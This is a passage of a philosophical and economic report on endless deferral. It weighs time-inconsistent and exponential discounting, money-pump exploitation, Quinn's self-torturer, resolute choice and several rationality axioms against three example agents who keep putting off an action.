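The limit on handovers needn't be known at the start. Suppose the first agent has rank ω, which is above every whole number. When it hands over, it must give its successor a whole number, say a million, and the chain counts down from there. The first agent could have chosen any whole number, so no fixed bound covers all possible chains, but every chain ends. Yudkowsky contrasts agents whose trust descends this way, who press after finitely many handovers, with agents whose trust can descend forever, who never press.

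Halpern and Moses change what would happen after a delay. They consider a line that may lose any finite number of messages but will deliver a message that the sender repeats forever. A plan to send the bit in every round works, but it makes each message seem unnecessary, since infinitely many others will follow. This is their "procrastinator's paradox", in which someone who only has to wash the dishes eventually can always safely leave them for one more day.

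In their solution, the sender sends the bit in the first round, and after that only if it sent it in the round before. The sender still sends the bit in every round, but if it ever skipped one, it would never send the bit again, so every message is now necessary.

The same rule would make agent 0 press the button if it believed that no later agent would press after a delay. But if agent 1 found that nobody had pressed, it would do better to press, so agent 0 has reason to doubt that agent 1 would follow the rule. Halpern and Moses note that a designer can build the rule into a computer, whereas people probably wouldn't believe that they would follow it.

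### When pressing has a cost

Now suppose that agents mind being the one to press, and that pressing lowers an agent's own payoff from 1 to 0.8. With δ = 0.9, an agent would wait two steps for another to press, which is worth 0.81, but not three, which is worth about 0.73. The agents can then settle into a pattern in which every third one is ready to press, much as the milder Agent A was ready to act every 22nd day.

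Without discounting, each agent would want to press if and only if no later agent was going to, and no pattern of presses in an endless chain fits that rule.

Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith, in *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate* (2025), study a group of agents that must perform a certain number of unpleasant actions within a fixed number of steps. Each agent wants to do as little as it can without putting the task too much at risk. They find that an agent tends to delay its share of the work. These agents have conflicting interests, so each would gain by binding the others to do the work, whereas agent 0 in the original chain sees no need to bind anyone.

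## Is endless deferral irrational if each delay is reasonable?

Agents who keep putting a goal off can lose money as well as the goal, because someone may charge them for each delay. Many economists and philosophers treat this kind of exploitation as the main evidence that a person's preferences are irrational.

### Paying for one more day

Suppose Agent A has an appointment to do X today, and a clerk will move it to tomorrow for a fee of 1. Doing X today is worth −1 to her. Doing it tomorrow is worth 9, or 8 after the fee, so she pays. The next day she faces the same choice and pays again. If she pays forever, her fees come to 10 when discounted to the first day, and she never does X. By her own standards on that day, this outcome (−10) is far worse than doing X at once (−1).

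Foresight partly protects her. If she knows how she will choose later and can cancel the appointment for free, she cancels it immediately because she knows she will never keep it. If she can't cancel, she will be ready to do X on every eighth day, for the same reason that the milder Agent A was ready on every 22nd, so she pays at most seven fees.

The clerk can charge Agent B too. B's bottle is worth 10 on Monday and improves by 10% a day, and his δ is 0.95. Waiting one day adds only 0.45 to its value on Monday, so he wouldn't pay the fee of 1 for that day alone. But paying for 18 days and then opening the bottle is worth about 10.03 to him on Monday, slightly more than opening it at once, so he starts paying. From the ninth day after Monday, each further day is worth more than the fee by itself, and he never has a reason to stop. If he never stops, he never opens the bottle and pays fees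 worth 20 in Monday's terms.

If the clerk closes after thirty days and both agents then act, we can value their results from the first day. A's fees and her late X are together worth about −9.2, a large loss. B's fees and his much better bottle are worth about 21.7, more than twice what he would have had on Monday. From her eighth payment on, A would have done better to do X on the first day. B ends up worse off if he opens the bottle after 17 payments or fewer, or if he never opens it.

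### Two trades that leave Alice worse off

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, shows how to exploit an agent called Alice with only two trades. Her preferences are time-invariant but not stationary. For her, delaying well-being by a day reduces its value to 80% if the delay starts in two days, but to 20% if the delay starts tomorrow.

On Monday, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. Someone offers her 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of Wednesday's. She accepts, because on Monday 30 units on Thursday are worth as much to her as 24 on Wednesday. On Tuesday, she can have 10 extra units on Wednesday if she gives up 40 of Thursday's. Those 40 are now worth only as much to her as 8 on Wednesday, so she accepts again.

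| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

Alice has made herself worse off on both days. Someone who doesn't discount would have accepted Monday's trade and refused Tuesday's.

Ahmed adds that Alice would make both trades even if she saw them coming. She will accept Tuesday's offer whatever she does on Monday, so refusing Monday's would leave her with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. Accepting both would leave her with 50 on each day. On Monday she values the first outcome at 86 of Wednesday's units and the second at 90.

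Ahmed challenges Derek Parfit's justification for discounting. Parfit thought people could reasonably care less about their distant future because fewer memories, beliefs and character traits connect them to it. But some of these connections last longer than others. Suppose half of them have a 90% chance of surviving each year and the other half have a 50% chance. About 70% then survive one year and 53% survive two. The two partners got these same weights by averaging their discount factors, and the weights aren't exponential. Parfit's reason would therefore support a kind of discounting that leaves people open to exploitation.

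Ahmed says that exploitation gives us a reason to call such preferences irrational, though he doesn't claim to have proved that they are. He adds that Alice is in any case cheating herself out of something she cares about. B discounts exponentially, so trades like Alice's can't exploit him, but the clerk's endless series of trades can.

### Do preferences have to stay the same?

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) distinguishes structural requirements of rationality, which concern whether a person's attitudes fit together, from substantive ones, which concern whether she has good reasons for them. Agent A's attitudes on any one day fit together. They conflict only with her attitudes on other days, so a structural case against her has to show that rationality also requires preferences to fit together over time.

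Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, doubts that rational preferences must stay consistent over time. To exploit Alice, someone has to know that she will change her mind and at what prices, and she may reasonably expect never to meet such a person. It also isn't always sensible to match one's earlier preferences, because people's tastes change, and they learn things and forget them. We would think it strange if someone bought a bright orange car only because they had wanted one ten years earlier.

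Callender also thinks economists exaggerate how much the shape of the discount curve matters. An exponential discounter can be so impatient that he spends his fortune in one weekend, while someone with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.24 differs so little from an exponential discounter with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 that she might never reverse a preference. Econlib's *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 2* discusses an experiment with 881 participants in which those whose preferences were inconsistent over time earned substantially more, because the consistent ones were consistently more impatient.

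These points help Alice more than Agent A. Alice loses only if someone offers her the right trades, whereas A misses out on X without anyone's interference, and new information or a change of taste can't excuse her. Businesses can also profit from people like her without knowing anything about them individually. Ahmed gives the example of annual gym memberships that people hardly use, though the researchers who studied these memberships thought overconfidence might explain the pattern.

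Callender constructs what he considers the best argument for exponential discounting. The threat of exploitation supports consistency, and the idea that favouring one date over another is arbitrary supports time invariance. Halevy's theorem shows that consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity.

In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene objects that philosophers who call such favouritism arbitrary reject all discounting. Citing them in support of a constant rate is like citing an anarchist, who thinks all taxation is theft, in support of a flat tax. Greene agrees with Callender that anyone who allows discounting should also allow inconsistent discounting. If different people may discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one person must always use the same rate.

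Greene thinks people shouldn't discount well-being for time at all. That would rule out A's special treatment of today, but it wouldn't help B, because without discounting there is no best date to drink a wine that keeps improving, even if it improves more and more slowly.

### Inconsistency from caring about the future

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that someone who cares directly about their well-being in every future period has to be time-inconsistent. Suppose you have won a trip to Hawaii that is two weeks away. Next week you will be better off because you will be looking forward to the trip. On one reading of the standard model, you overlook this today. On another, you take it into account but care about the trip only through next week's well-being. Galperti and Strulovici see no reason why you shouldn't care directly about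 your well-being in every future week.

Suppose a person's well-being today consists of today's pleasure plus 1/2 of tomorrow's well-being, 1/4 of the next day's, 1/8 of the day after's and so on, over a finite future. A pleasure two days away counts directly, with a weight of 1/4. It also counts through tomorrow's well-being, with a weight of 1/2 × 1/2, so its total weight is 1/2. Pleasures on all later days also have a total weight of 1/2.

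Laibson's reluctant exerciser has these weights. On Monday she wants to exercise on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she no longer wants to. Suppose the benefit comes on Wednesday. On Monday she counts it twice, once directly and once because it improves Tuesday's well-being. On Tuesday she counts it only once, while she counts the effort in full. Galperti and Strulovici prove that a person with time-invariant preferences is consistent only if she cares about nothing beyond today's consumption and tomorrow's well-being.

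They also use their model to explain why people postpone treats. Suppose someone puts weights of 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on on her future well-being, and has a bottle of wine that will go off after five days. Drinking it counts for 1 today, 0.6 tomorrow and about 1.24 in five days, so she plans to open it on the fifth day. Two days later, the last day is three days away and drinking the wine then counts for only 0.86, compared with 1 for drinking it now, so she opens it.

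A person like this can still lose to trades like Alice's, because her preferences are time-invariant but not stationary. Galperti and Strulovici show that inconsistency can arise without neglect of the future, but they don't think it is harmless. They expect generations that care about all their descendants to want lower carbon emissions but put off the cuts. Their premise is also open to doubt, because counting a pleasure again for every earlier day it improves may seem like counting it too often.

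### Can the selves strike a bargain?

Another defence of inconsistent people is that their selves on different days can have different goals without working against each other, just as two people can. These selves can bargain, or have someone else enforce a promise. A self who foresees that a later one will undo a trade can also refuse to pay for it.

Alice's case shows that foresight alone isn't always enough to keep someone to a plan, but a deposit could. On Monday, she values a schedule of 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday at 112, but she expects to end up with one she values at only 90. On Tuesday, she values the original schedule at 58 and an offer of 50 units on each day instead at 60, so she is slightly tempted to switch. If she deposits 3 of Wednesday's units with a friend, who will keep them if she accepts the offer, accepting is worth only 57, so she refuses and loses nothing.

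But Alice needs the friend. By Tuesday, Monday's Alice is gone and can't reward or punish anyone, so Tuesday's Alice has no reason of her own to keep a promise to her. Likewise, Agent A's contract to do X tomorrow works only if someone will collect the penalty. An inconsistent person may be hard to exploit, but only if she has reliable ways to bind herself. B's selves already agree on how to compare any two dates, so they have nothing to bargain over.

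### When no single step seems wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", a man whose preferences never change and who faces only a finite number of choices, but who still ends up in a terrible position. He wears a device that passes an electric current through his body and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down.

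Quinn's self-torturer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the higher one with its extra $10,000. But at setting 1,000 he would be in excruciating pain, and he would rather stay at 0 than have the $10 million, so his preferences form a cycle. If he follows them each week, he reaches a setting that he would have given up all the money to avoid. Quinn thought most of us resemble the self-torturer. For example, one more bite of food is enjoyable and doesn't visibly change our weight, but many more bites do change it visibly.

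One objection is that a difference in pain may matter even if he can't feel it. Suppose the pain at setting s is as bad for him as losing 10 × s² dollars. Moving from 499 to 500 then adds pain as bad as losing $9,990, which is less than the $10,000 he receives, but moving from 500 to 501 adds pain as bad as losing $10,010. He should stop at 500. By 1,000, the pain has cancelled out the $10 million he has received. On this view every step after 500 is a tiny mistake, so not every step is reasonable. Quinn's puzzle remains for anyone who thinks that pains a person can't tell apart are equally bad for him.

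Tenenbaum and Raffman, whose example of writing a book resembles Agent C's case, think the trouble comes from the vagueness of the goal. No single setting makes the difference between avoiding extreme pain and suffering it. Similarly, someone who takes a break from an important memo to surf the web can always surf for one more second and still finish. They argue that, to serve a larger goal, a rational person may at any moment do something other than what would be best at that moment, and must do so often enough to achieve the goal. The web surfer needn't have decided in advance when to stop. If she surfs until it is too late, she has been irrational over the whole period, even if not in any particular second.

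Agent C would have to use this permission only once, by holding the party on a day when she would rather not. But the permission doesn't determine which day that should be. The memo becomes harder to finish as time runs out, whereas C can always hold the party another day, and she breaks the requirement only if she delays the party forever.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reject any requirement on whole sequences of choices. They argue that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about the whole sequence couldn't motivate anyone. On their view, if each choice was rational, the agent has violated no requirement of decision theory.

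The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou points out that a person whose preferences form a circle can't rank the outcomes but may still find some acceptable and others unacceptable. Andreou thinks instrumental rationality requires taking these judgments into account as well as preferences. A procrastinator might prefer each further delay and still find the result, such as an old age without savings, unacceptable. She would then have a reason to stop before she got there, even though she preferred the next delay to stopping.

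Duncan MacIntosh has pointed out that the idea of an unacceptable situation needs more explanation. It may also have no sharp boundary. If the self-torturer can't feel the difference between 600 and 601, he may find it hard to say that one is acceptable and the other isn't. B's case has a clear boundary, since opening the bottle on any day is acceptable and never opening it is not. But on any day, he can wait one more day without crossing that boundary.

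### Sticking to a plan

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier propose a remedy that leaves preferences as they are. A resolute person adopts a good plan and carries it out, even if something else looks better when the time comes. They consider this rational, not a useful kind of irrationality. They think an act is rational if it follows from the way of deliberating that best serves a person's concerns, and always choosing the best act of the moment can serve those concerns badly.

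This works well for Agent A. On Monday she plans to do X on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does it, although by then she would rather not. She doesn't need a contract, and she refuses to pay the clerk. Her Monday preferences also determine which day she should plan for.

B's preferences don't. If he resolves to open the bottle 100 days after Monday, his plan is worth about 816 on Monday, compared with 10 for opening it at once. When the day comes, he opens it even though waiting one more day would be worth 4.5% more. He has escaped endless deferral by picking a date that he knew was worse than the day after it. Being resolute makes him keep to the date but gives him no reason to choose it.

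Michael Bratman gives a related reason for keeping to plans: people should consider how they will see things when the plan ends. A saver who keeps changing her plan will regret it when she retires with nothing. B can expect some regret whatever date he chooses for opening the bottle, but if he never opens it, he never reaches an end from which to look back.

The main objection to resoluteness comes from Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you would be paid in the morning, so you would gain nothing by drinking it. But if you know you won't drink it, you probably can't intend to. McClennen and Gauthier conclude that it is rational to plan to drink the toxin and then to drink it. Many philosophers who agree that the self-torturer should stop think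 that drinking the toxin would be absurd.

### Agents who can't bind themselves

Arntzenius and colleagues keep ordinary decision theory and accept that it can lead rational people to disaster. In their example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within an hour. God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. She most wants to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible.

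Eve is better off taking any particular piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, one more won't get her expelled. If she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway and may as well have the extra piece. But if she takes every piece for this reason, she loses the Garden.

If Eve can choose all the pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues think she should take some large finite number. No number is best, so no one can tell her exactly how many to take. When she chooses piece by piece, she does well if she can bind herself, for example to take the first million and no more. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after a million pieces she will have good reason to take another. If she can't bind herself and is sure that no choice affects her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece. On their view, she suffers because she can't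 bind herself, not because she is irrational.

The binding has to be extremely reliable. If Eve had even a one-in-ten-million independent chance of giving in to each later piece, she would almost certainly take infinitely many. Agent B, by contrast, would be saved by a small daily chance of opening the bottle by mistake, since he needs to open it only once.

A more important difference between B and Eve is that she gains from each piece whatever she does later, whereas waiting is better for B only if he will eventually open the bottle. If he never will, he should open it now. So if he knew his future choices, he would have to open the bottle on a given day if and only if he would never open it later. Like the agents with the button, he can't follow such a rule. So if B waits forever, he must be wrong every day about what he will do later, and each delay is reasonable only given that mistaken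 belief.

Arntzenius and colleagues make a similar diagnosis of a man in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven for one day in Hell, and at the end of that day makes the same offer again, with all the days in Heaven still to come. The man accepts every time and stays in Hell forever. They say he goes wrong because he doesn't consider which later offers he will accept.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, objects to blaming Eve's disaster on her inability to bind herself. An Eve who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different problem. Her success in that problem doesn't excuse a theory that leads her to disaster when she can't bind herself. Omniscience would be useful too, but we still expect a decision theory to give sensible advice to people who aren't omniscient.

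Meacham shows that other theories avoid the disaster without binding. Under one of them, which he calls cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what she would have bound herself at the start to do, if she could have. When no option is best and values have no upper limit, Meacham lets agents choose any option whose value is above some very high threshold. If 1,000 in Monday's terms is high enough for B, he may plan to open the bottle 105 days after Monday or on any later day.

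But Meacham acknowledges that his theory permits Eve to stop but doesn't require it, whereas resolute choice requires her to stop if she has planned to. Similarly, after 105 days the theory permits B to open the bottle, but it also permits him to plan to open it on day 106, and on day 106 it permits him to plan to open it on day 107.

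## Which extra axioms would forbid the agent, and what do they cost?

Theories of choice such as Meacham's are attempts to find a sensible way to act on B's preferences. We could instead forbid those preferences by adding an axiom to exponential discounting. The table compares six such axioms and shows which agents each one forbids.

| Axiom | Requirement | Forbids A? | Forbids B? | Forbids C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
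| Dynamic consistency | If two plans are the same until day r, today's ranking of them matches the ranking on day r | Yes | No | No |
| Continuity at infinity | For any amount ε above 0, there is a day K such that plans which agree up to day K differ in value by less than ε | No | Yes | No |
| Countable agglomeration | Whoever wants φ₁, wants φ₂ and so on without end also wants all of them together | No | No | Yes |
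| Now beats never | If X on some later day is better than never, so is X today | Only the original version | No | No |
| Impatience | A good outcome is better sooner than later | Yes | Only if X counts as the same outcome every day | No |
| A day to act | If X on some day is better than never, there is a day on which, when it comes, doing X is best | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Several of these axioms concern rankings. C has only a list of wants, so she can't break them.

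### The price of dynamic consistency

Dynamic consistency forbids A, who changes her ranking overnight, but allows B, who never changes his.

By Halevy's theorem, a consistent person with time-invariant preferences must also have stationary preferences, and stationarity is hard to defend on its own. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes someone who never wants fish two days running. Over three days, she may prefer fish, then vegetables, then fish to vegetables, then fish, then vegetables, but prefer the second menu if both follow a day of fish. This seems reasonable even if she would enjoy the second fish as much as the first.

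The economists Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein included stationarity in a well-known set of axioms for exponential discounting in 1982. But they said they knew of "no persuasive argument" that stationarity is psychologically realistic (quoted in Manzini and Mariotti, *Choice Over Time*, 2007).

Many people don't seem to have stationary preferences. Dean's lecture notes, *Time Preferences* (2022), describe an experiment in which 60% of thirsty people chose some juice immediately over twice as much in five minutes. When both options were delayed by twenty minutes, only 30% chose the smaller drink. If their preferences are time-invariant, many will change their minds once the twenty minutes have passed.

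A person can be consistent without being stationary if she ties her preferences to calendar dates, as Rasmusen's planner does. She must then keep the weights she first gave those dates, even if she would now weigh them differently.

### Continuity at infinity and best plans

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger take their definition of continuity at infinity from a 1983 paper by the game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. If U gives the value of a history, then for every ε > 0 there must be some K such that

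|U(w) − U(w′)| < ε

whenever the histories w and w′ agree up to day K.

Before day n, doing X on day n is the same as never doing X. The axiom therefore requires the value of doing X on day n to approach the value of never doing it as n grows. If never doing X is worth 0, this is the vanishing-value condition from earlier in this report, which guarantees a best date, so the axiom forbids every version of B.

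Continuity at infinity also guarantees a best plan if the agent has finitely many options each day. There is an infinite list of plans whose values approach the least upper bound on the value of any plan. Infinitely many of these plans must share a first choice, infinitely many of those must also share a second choice, and so on. Together, the shared choices make up a plan, and for any number of days, infinitely many plans on the list match it for that long. By continuity at infinity, its value must equal the least upper bound, so no plan is better.

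If we apply this construction to B's plans to open the bottle on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and so on, the shared choice each day is to wait, so the result is the plan "never", which is worth 0. Only continuity at infinity would link its value to the values of the listed plans.

He and Sun (2020) credit Fudenberg and Levine with the corresponding result for games. A game that never ends still has an equilibrium if it is continuous at infinity and its players have finitely many actions.

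The restriction to finitely many options matters because someone offered prizes worth 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on has no best choice, even if she must choose today. Furukawa's *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws* reports David Blackwell's proof that an agent who discounts has an optimal strategy when she has finitely many actions. Blackwell also proved that when her set of actions is countably infinite, she has a strategy within ε of the best possible value, for any ε above 0.

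Blackwell's results assume that payoffs are bounded. If every day's payoff lies between 0 and M, what happens after the first K days can change a plan's value by at most δᴷ·M/(1 − δ). This bound tends to 0 as K grows, so continuity at infinity holds.

*A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1971) shows what can go wrong when payoffs are unbounded. In its example, a system moves through states 1, 2, 3 and so on until the agent stops it. Stopping in state n gives a payoff of (1 − 1/n)/δⁿ. With δ = 0.9, the first four payoffs are 0, 0.62, 0.91 and 1.14, and later ones grow without limit.

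From state 1, stopping in state n is worth (1 − 1/n)/0.9, because the growth in the payoffs cancels the discounting. The values start at 0, 0.56, 0.74 and 0.83, and approach 1.11 without reaching it. Stopping one state later is therefore always slightly better, but never stopping is worth 0. This agent is a version of B who discounts exponentially and for whom no plan is worth more than 1.11 today. So a limit on the value of plans does not guarantee that a best plan exists.

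### Axioms for ranking whole futures

Some sets of axioms for exponential discounting already imply continuity at infinity. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied rankings of infinite consumption programs, which specify what a person consumes in every period. He showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience for broad classes of programs.

HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five postulates:

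- **Continuity:** small changes to a program make only small changes to its value.
- **Sensitivity:** what happens in the first period can make a difference.
- **Non-complementarity:** the ranking of first-period outcomes doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows doesn't depend on the first period.
- **Stationarity:** if two programs start with the same period, removing it and moving everything else forward doesn't change their ranking.
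- **Boundedness:** there is a best program and a worst one.

Boundedness does not forbid B, because it concerns all conceivable programs, not just the ones he can choose. B might think that drinking a perfect wine every day is the best conceivable program and still have no best day to open the bottle he owns.

The postulates forbid B for another reason. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, show that the postulates imply an upper limit on utility, even without the boundedness postulate. If utility had no limit, some program's consumption would add more than 1 to the discounted total every day. Its total would be infinite, so it would have to rank above every program with a finite total. This would leave a break in the scale of values, but Koopmans assumed that the scale had no breaks. Bounded utility and a discount factor below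 1 together imply continuity at infinity.

Bleichrodt and colleagues consider the limit on utility an unintended side effect. They remove it by ranking only programs whose discounted utility is finite, and they replace full continuity at infinity with a weaker condition, tail robustness. If a program is better than consuming the same thing, β, every day, tail robustness requires it to stay better when β replaces everything after a sufficiently distant date. Likewise, a program that is worse than consuming β every day must stay worse after such a replacement.

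There is a proof that tail robustness, stationarity and a few other conditions hold exactly when a person maximizes exponentially discounted utility. B is an exponential discounter, so these axioms can't forbid B from always putting off opening the bottle. Tail robustness covers only replacing the distant future with the same consumption every day, whereas continuity at infinity also covers futures in which B opens a much better bottle.

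Tail robustness would forbid B if his preferences also had to cover a program of drinking one of these ever-improving wines every day, since the program's total discounted utility would be infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues work out a case in which consumption can grow by a factor of g each day and utility is consumption raised to the power s. The axiom then requires δ·gˢ to be less than 1. For B's bottle, s is 1 and the product is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, which is too high. If his enjoyment rose only with the square root of the wine's quality, the product would be about 0.996, so he would satisfy the condition and open the bottle on Monday.

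Tail robustness does forbid another of their examples, an agent like B. Suppose cake has a utility of 1 and bread 0. Under a formula with a "discount" factor of 2, n days of cake followed by bread forever has a value of 2ⁿ − 1, but cake forever has a value of −1. This agent always prefers to switch to bread a day later, but ranks never switching below switching on any day.

Dean says that exponential discounting follows from stationarity and a condition on trade-offs between periods, "along with some technical axioms". The agent's preferences satisfy stationarity and all of the other axioms except tail robustness, which is one of the technical axioms, so only tail robustness rules out the agent.

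### How much the distant future must count

Continuity at infinity requires the distant future to count for almost nothing. Anyone who accepts the axiom for histories of flourishing civilisations must therefore agree that there is some date at which such a civilisation could end and its history still be almost as good as if it had lasted forever.

Suppose a good year is worth 1 and the yearly discount factor is 0.999. A civilisation that lasts forever is worth 1,000, and one that ends after 10,000 years is worth about 999.95. An agent with these values would give up everything after year 10,000 for 17 extra good days now. A discount factor of 0.999999 only moves the date to about ten million years.

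*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* reports that Frank Ramsey, a founder of discounted utility theory, called discounting future utility "ethically indefensible". It also explains that people who think the timing of a benefit doesn't matter in itself can still give less weight to a future benefit because it is uncertain.

This suggests a version of the axiom that is easier to accept. Dean shows that if the world has the same chance, 1 − δ, of ending in each period, someone who maximizes expected utility will weight an outcome in t periods by δᵗ. With δ = 0.999 per year, her plans for life after year 10,000 hardly matter, because the world has only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting that long. Continuity at infinity can then hold for her plans even if she thinks a civilisation that lasted forever would be far better than one that ended.

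But this version depends on the risk not falling too quickly. If it fell like Harry's risk of changing his mind in the earlier example, the world would have a real chance of lasting forever, and her plans for the distant future would matter however far ahead she looked. Even a constant risk doesn't stop B if his bottle improves faster than the risk reduces its expected value.

Half of the axiom is enough to rule out B. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger note that the operations researcher Matthew Sobel used a one-sided condition of this kind in 1975. It allows a plan's value to jump up at infinity, but not down. If the plans in a sequence agree with plan p for longer and longer, and each is worth at least v, then p must be worth at least v too. B's plans to open the bottle are all worth at least 10, so "never" would have to be worth at least 10, but B values it at 0.

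The one-sided axiom allows someone to think that a civilisation that lasts forever is far better than any that ends. But it forbids simply wanting X to happen eventually. Suppose an agent values every history in which X happens at 1 and every other history at 0. Doing X on day n is worth 1 for every n, so the axiom would require never doing X to be worth 1 as well, rather than 0. Nothing is obviously wrong with this agent, who could satisfy her goal completely by doing X today.

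### Treating wants like beliefs

Countable agglomeration forbids C by treating her wants like beliefs held with certainty. In standard probability theory, if each statement in an endless list has probability 1, so does the claim that they are all true. C therefore couldn't be certain that the party would happen and also certain, for each day, that it wouldn't happen that day.

Beliefs have to fit together like this because a person who believes several things takes them all to be true of the same world. But wants can conflict even when a person understands her situation perfectly. Someone may want to spend July in Rome and also want to spend it in Oslo, knowing that she can't do both. By agglomeration, she should want to do both. If we add that a rational person never wants the impossible, then being torn between the two holidays is irrational.

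*Agglomeration of ‘Ought’* gives a simple example of why we can't take agglomeration for granted. Alice may be able to afford a Prius or a Camry, but not both. We would need a separate argument to show whether wants work the same way.

The axiom is more plausible for intentions than for wants, because people act on their intentions. If C intended to hold a party but also intended, for each day, not to hold it that day, she couldn't carry out all her intentions. But if the axiom covered only intentions, it would no longer forbid her original list of wants.

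### Are the three axioms independent?

Dynamic consistency, continuity at infinity and countable agglomeration are independent, because an agent can break any one of them while satisfying the other two.

A breaks only dynamic consistency. On any day, the value she assigns to doing X approaches 0 as the day of doing it gets later, and 0 is also the value of never doing it, so her values satisfy continuity at infinity. Suppose each day she wants whatever is true in the history she ranks highest. On Monday, she does X on Tuesday in that history. Everything she wants on Monday is true in it, so those wants can all be satisfied together. We would get a want never to do X only by combining her wants from different days.

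B breaks only continuity at infinity. His ranking is consistent, and we can give him wants that agglomerate by supposing that he wants whatever is true in every history in which he opens the bottle. He then wants to open it someday, but he doesn't want to rule out opening it on any particular day. Any number of these wants, even infinitely many, are satisfied together in each of those histories.

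C breaks only countable agglomeration. She has the same wants every day, and the axioms about rankings don't apply to her. Even if we give her a ranking that satisfies them, she can keep her wants. For example, suppose she values a party at 10 whenever it happens and discounts with δ = 0.9. She then ranks a party today first, while her wants express a reluctance she feels about each particular day.

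In C's case, this assumes that her wants needn't follow from her ranking. Linguists have studied a similar connection to explain words like "must". *The Limit Assumption* (Kaufmann 2017) compares two definitions. In the simpler one, something must be so if it is true in all the best possible worlds. But if no world is best, every statement passes this test, even a contradiction. Applied to wants, this definition would make B want everything.

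The other definition, from David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, doesn't require a best world. Under it, someone like B, who can compare all the options, wants whatever is true in every history above some point in his ranking. As we saw with the party, B then wants everything C wants.

Countable agglomeration then forbids B as well as C. For an agent who can compare all the options and never wants the impossible, it amounts to requiring a best option. If there is a best option, everything she wants is true in it. Otherwise, for each option she wants something better, and no option satisfies all those wants.

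Kaufmann shows that when some options aren't comparable, the two definitions can disagree even when there is an option that nothing beats. For example, B might be unable to compare opening his wine with going to a concert. Nothing would beat the concert, but there would still be no best day to open the wine.

### If later beats never, must now beat never?

One proposed axiom is meant to forbid all endless deferral. Under it, if doing X on some later day is better than never doing it, then doing X today must also be better than never doing it.

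This is a version of the now-or-never test, so the original Agent A breaks it and the milder one satisfies it.

B also satisfies the axiom every day, because opening the bottle is always better than never opening it. So the axiom can't forbid an agent who waits because a later day is even better. C can satisfy it too, if she prefers a party today to no party.

It also rules out people with good reasons to wait. A student may prefer never taking an exam to taking it today, when she is sure to fail, but still want to take it in June after she has studied. The tired swimmer may prefer never swimming to swimming today, but still want to swim on Thursday.

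### Must a good thing be better sooner?

Fishburn and Rubinstein used a stronger axiom, impatience. Manzini and Mariotti state it for dated outcomes, where (x, t) means receiving x at time t. If s is earlier than t, then (x, s) is better than (x, t) when x is positive, and equally good when x is 0. The other four axioms are that the ranking is complete and transitive, that more is better, that preferences are continuous, and that they are stationary. The five axioms imply that the person ranks dated outcomes by δᵗ·u(x).

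If X is the same good outcome whenever it happens, impatience alone makes today the best date and so forbids both versions of A, even without stationarity or a constant discount rate.

Whether the axiom forbids B depends on how we describe the outcomes. If a wine worth 10 and a wine worth 11 count as different outcomes, B satisfies all five axioms, because he ranks dated outcomes by 0.95ᵗ·x. He always prefers to have a wine of a given quality sooner, but on Monday he prefers a wine worth 11 on Tuesday to one worth 10 immediately. If we describe the outcome only as "opening the bottle", he breaks the axiom.

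Many people who have a good reason to wait would also break the impatience axiom. *A General Theory of Time Preferences* (Ok and Masatlioglu, 2003) also assumes that people prefer any given prize sooner, and applies its theory to deciding when to cut down a tree. Someone who lets a young tree grow can satisfy the axiom if the outcome is the amount of timber, but not if it is just "cutting down the tree". Strotz would break the axiom by saving his champagne for his birthday, unless champagne on a birthday counts as a different outcome.

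Manzini and Mariotti consider impatience reasonable in some contexts but not in others. As an axiom, it allows B if we describe outcomes in detail, but if we describe them more simply, it forbids both B and the person who lets the tree grow.

Requiring a lower discount factor wouldn't solve this. Manzini and Mariotti stress that the same preferences over dated outcomes fit any δ between 0 and 1 if we adjust u. Ranking wines by 0.95ᵗ·x, for example, gives the same order as ranking them by about 0.9ᵗ·x^2.05. B seems less patient in the second description but makes the same choices. A lower δ changes his preferences only if something else determines u.

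### Must there be a day to act?

The last axiom in the table forbids all three agents. It requires that if an agent prefers doing X someday to never doing it, there is a date on which, when it comes, doing X is best for that agent. A and B have no such date because they always prefer a later day. To rule out C, we have to take "best" to cover what she wants as well as any ranking she has. She then has no such date either, because for each day, she wants the party not to be on that day.

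But the axiom comes close to restating the demand. Anyone who breaks it prefers doing X someday to never doing it, yet there is no day on which they find it best to do X. That is the agent we wanted to forbid, so the axiom gives no independent reason to call that agent irrational.

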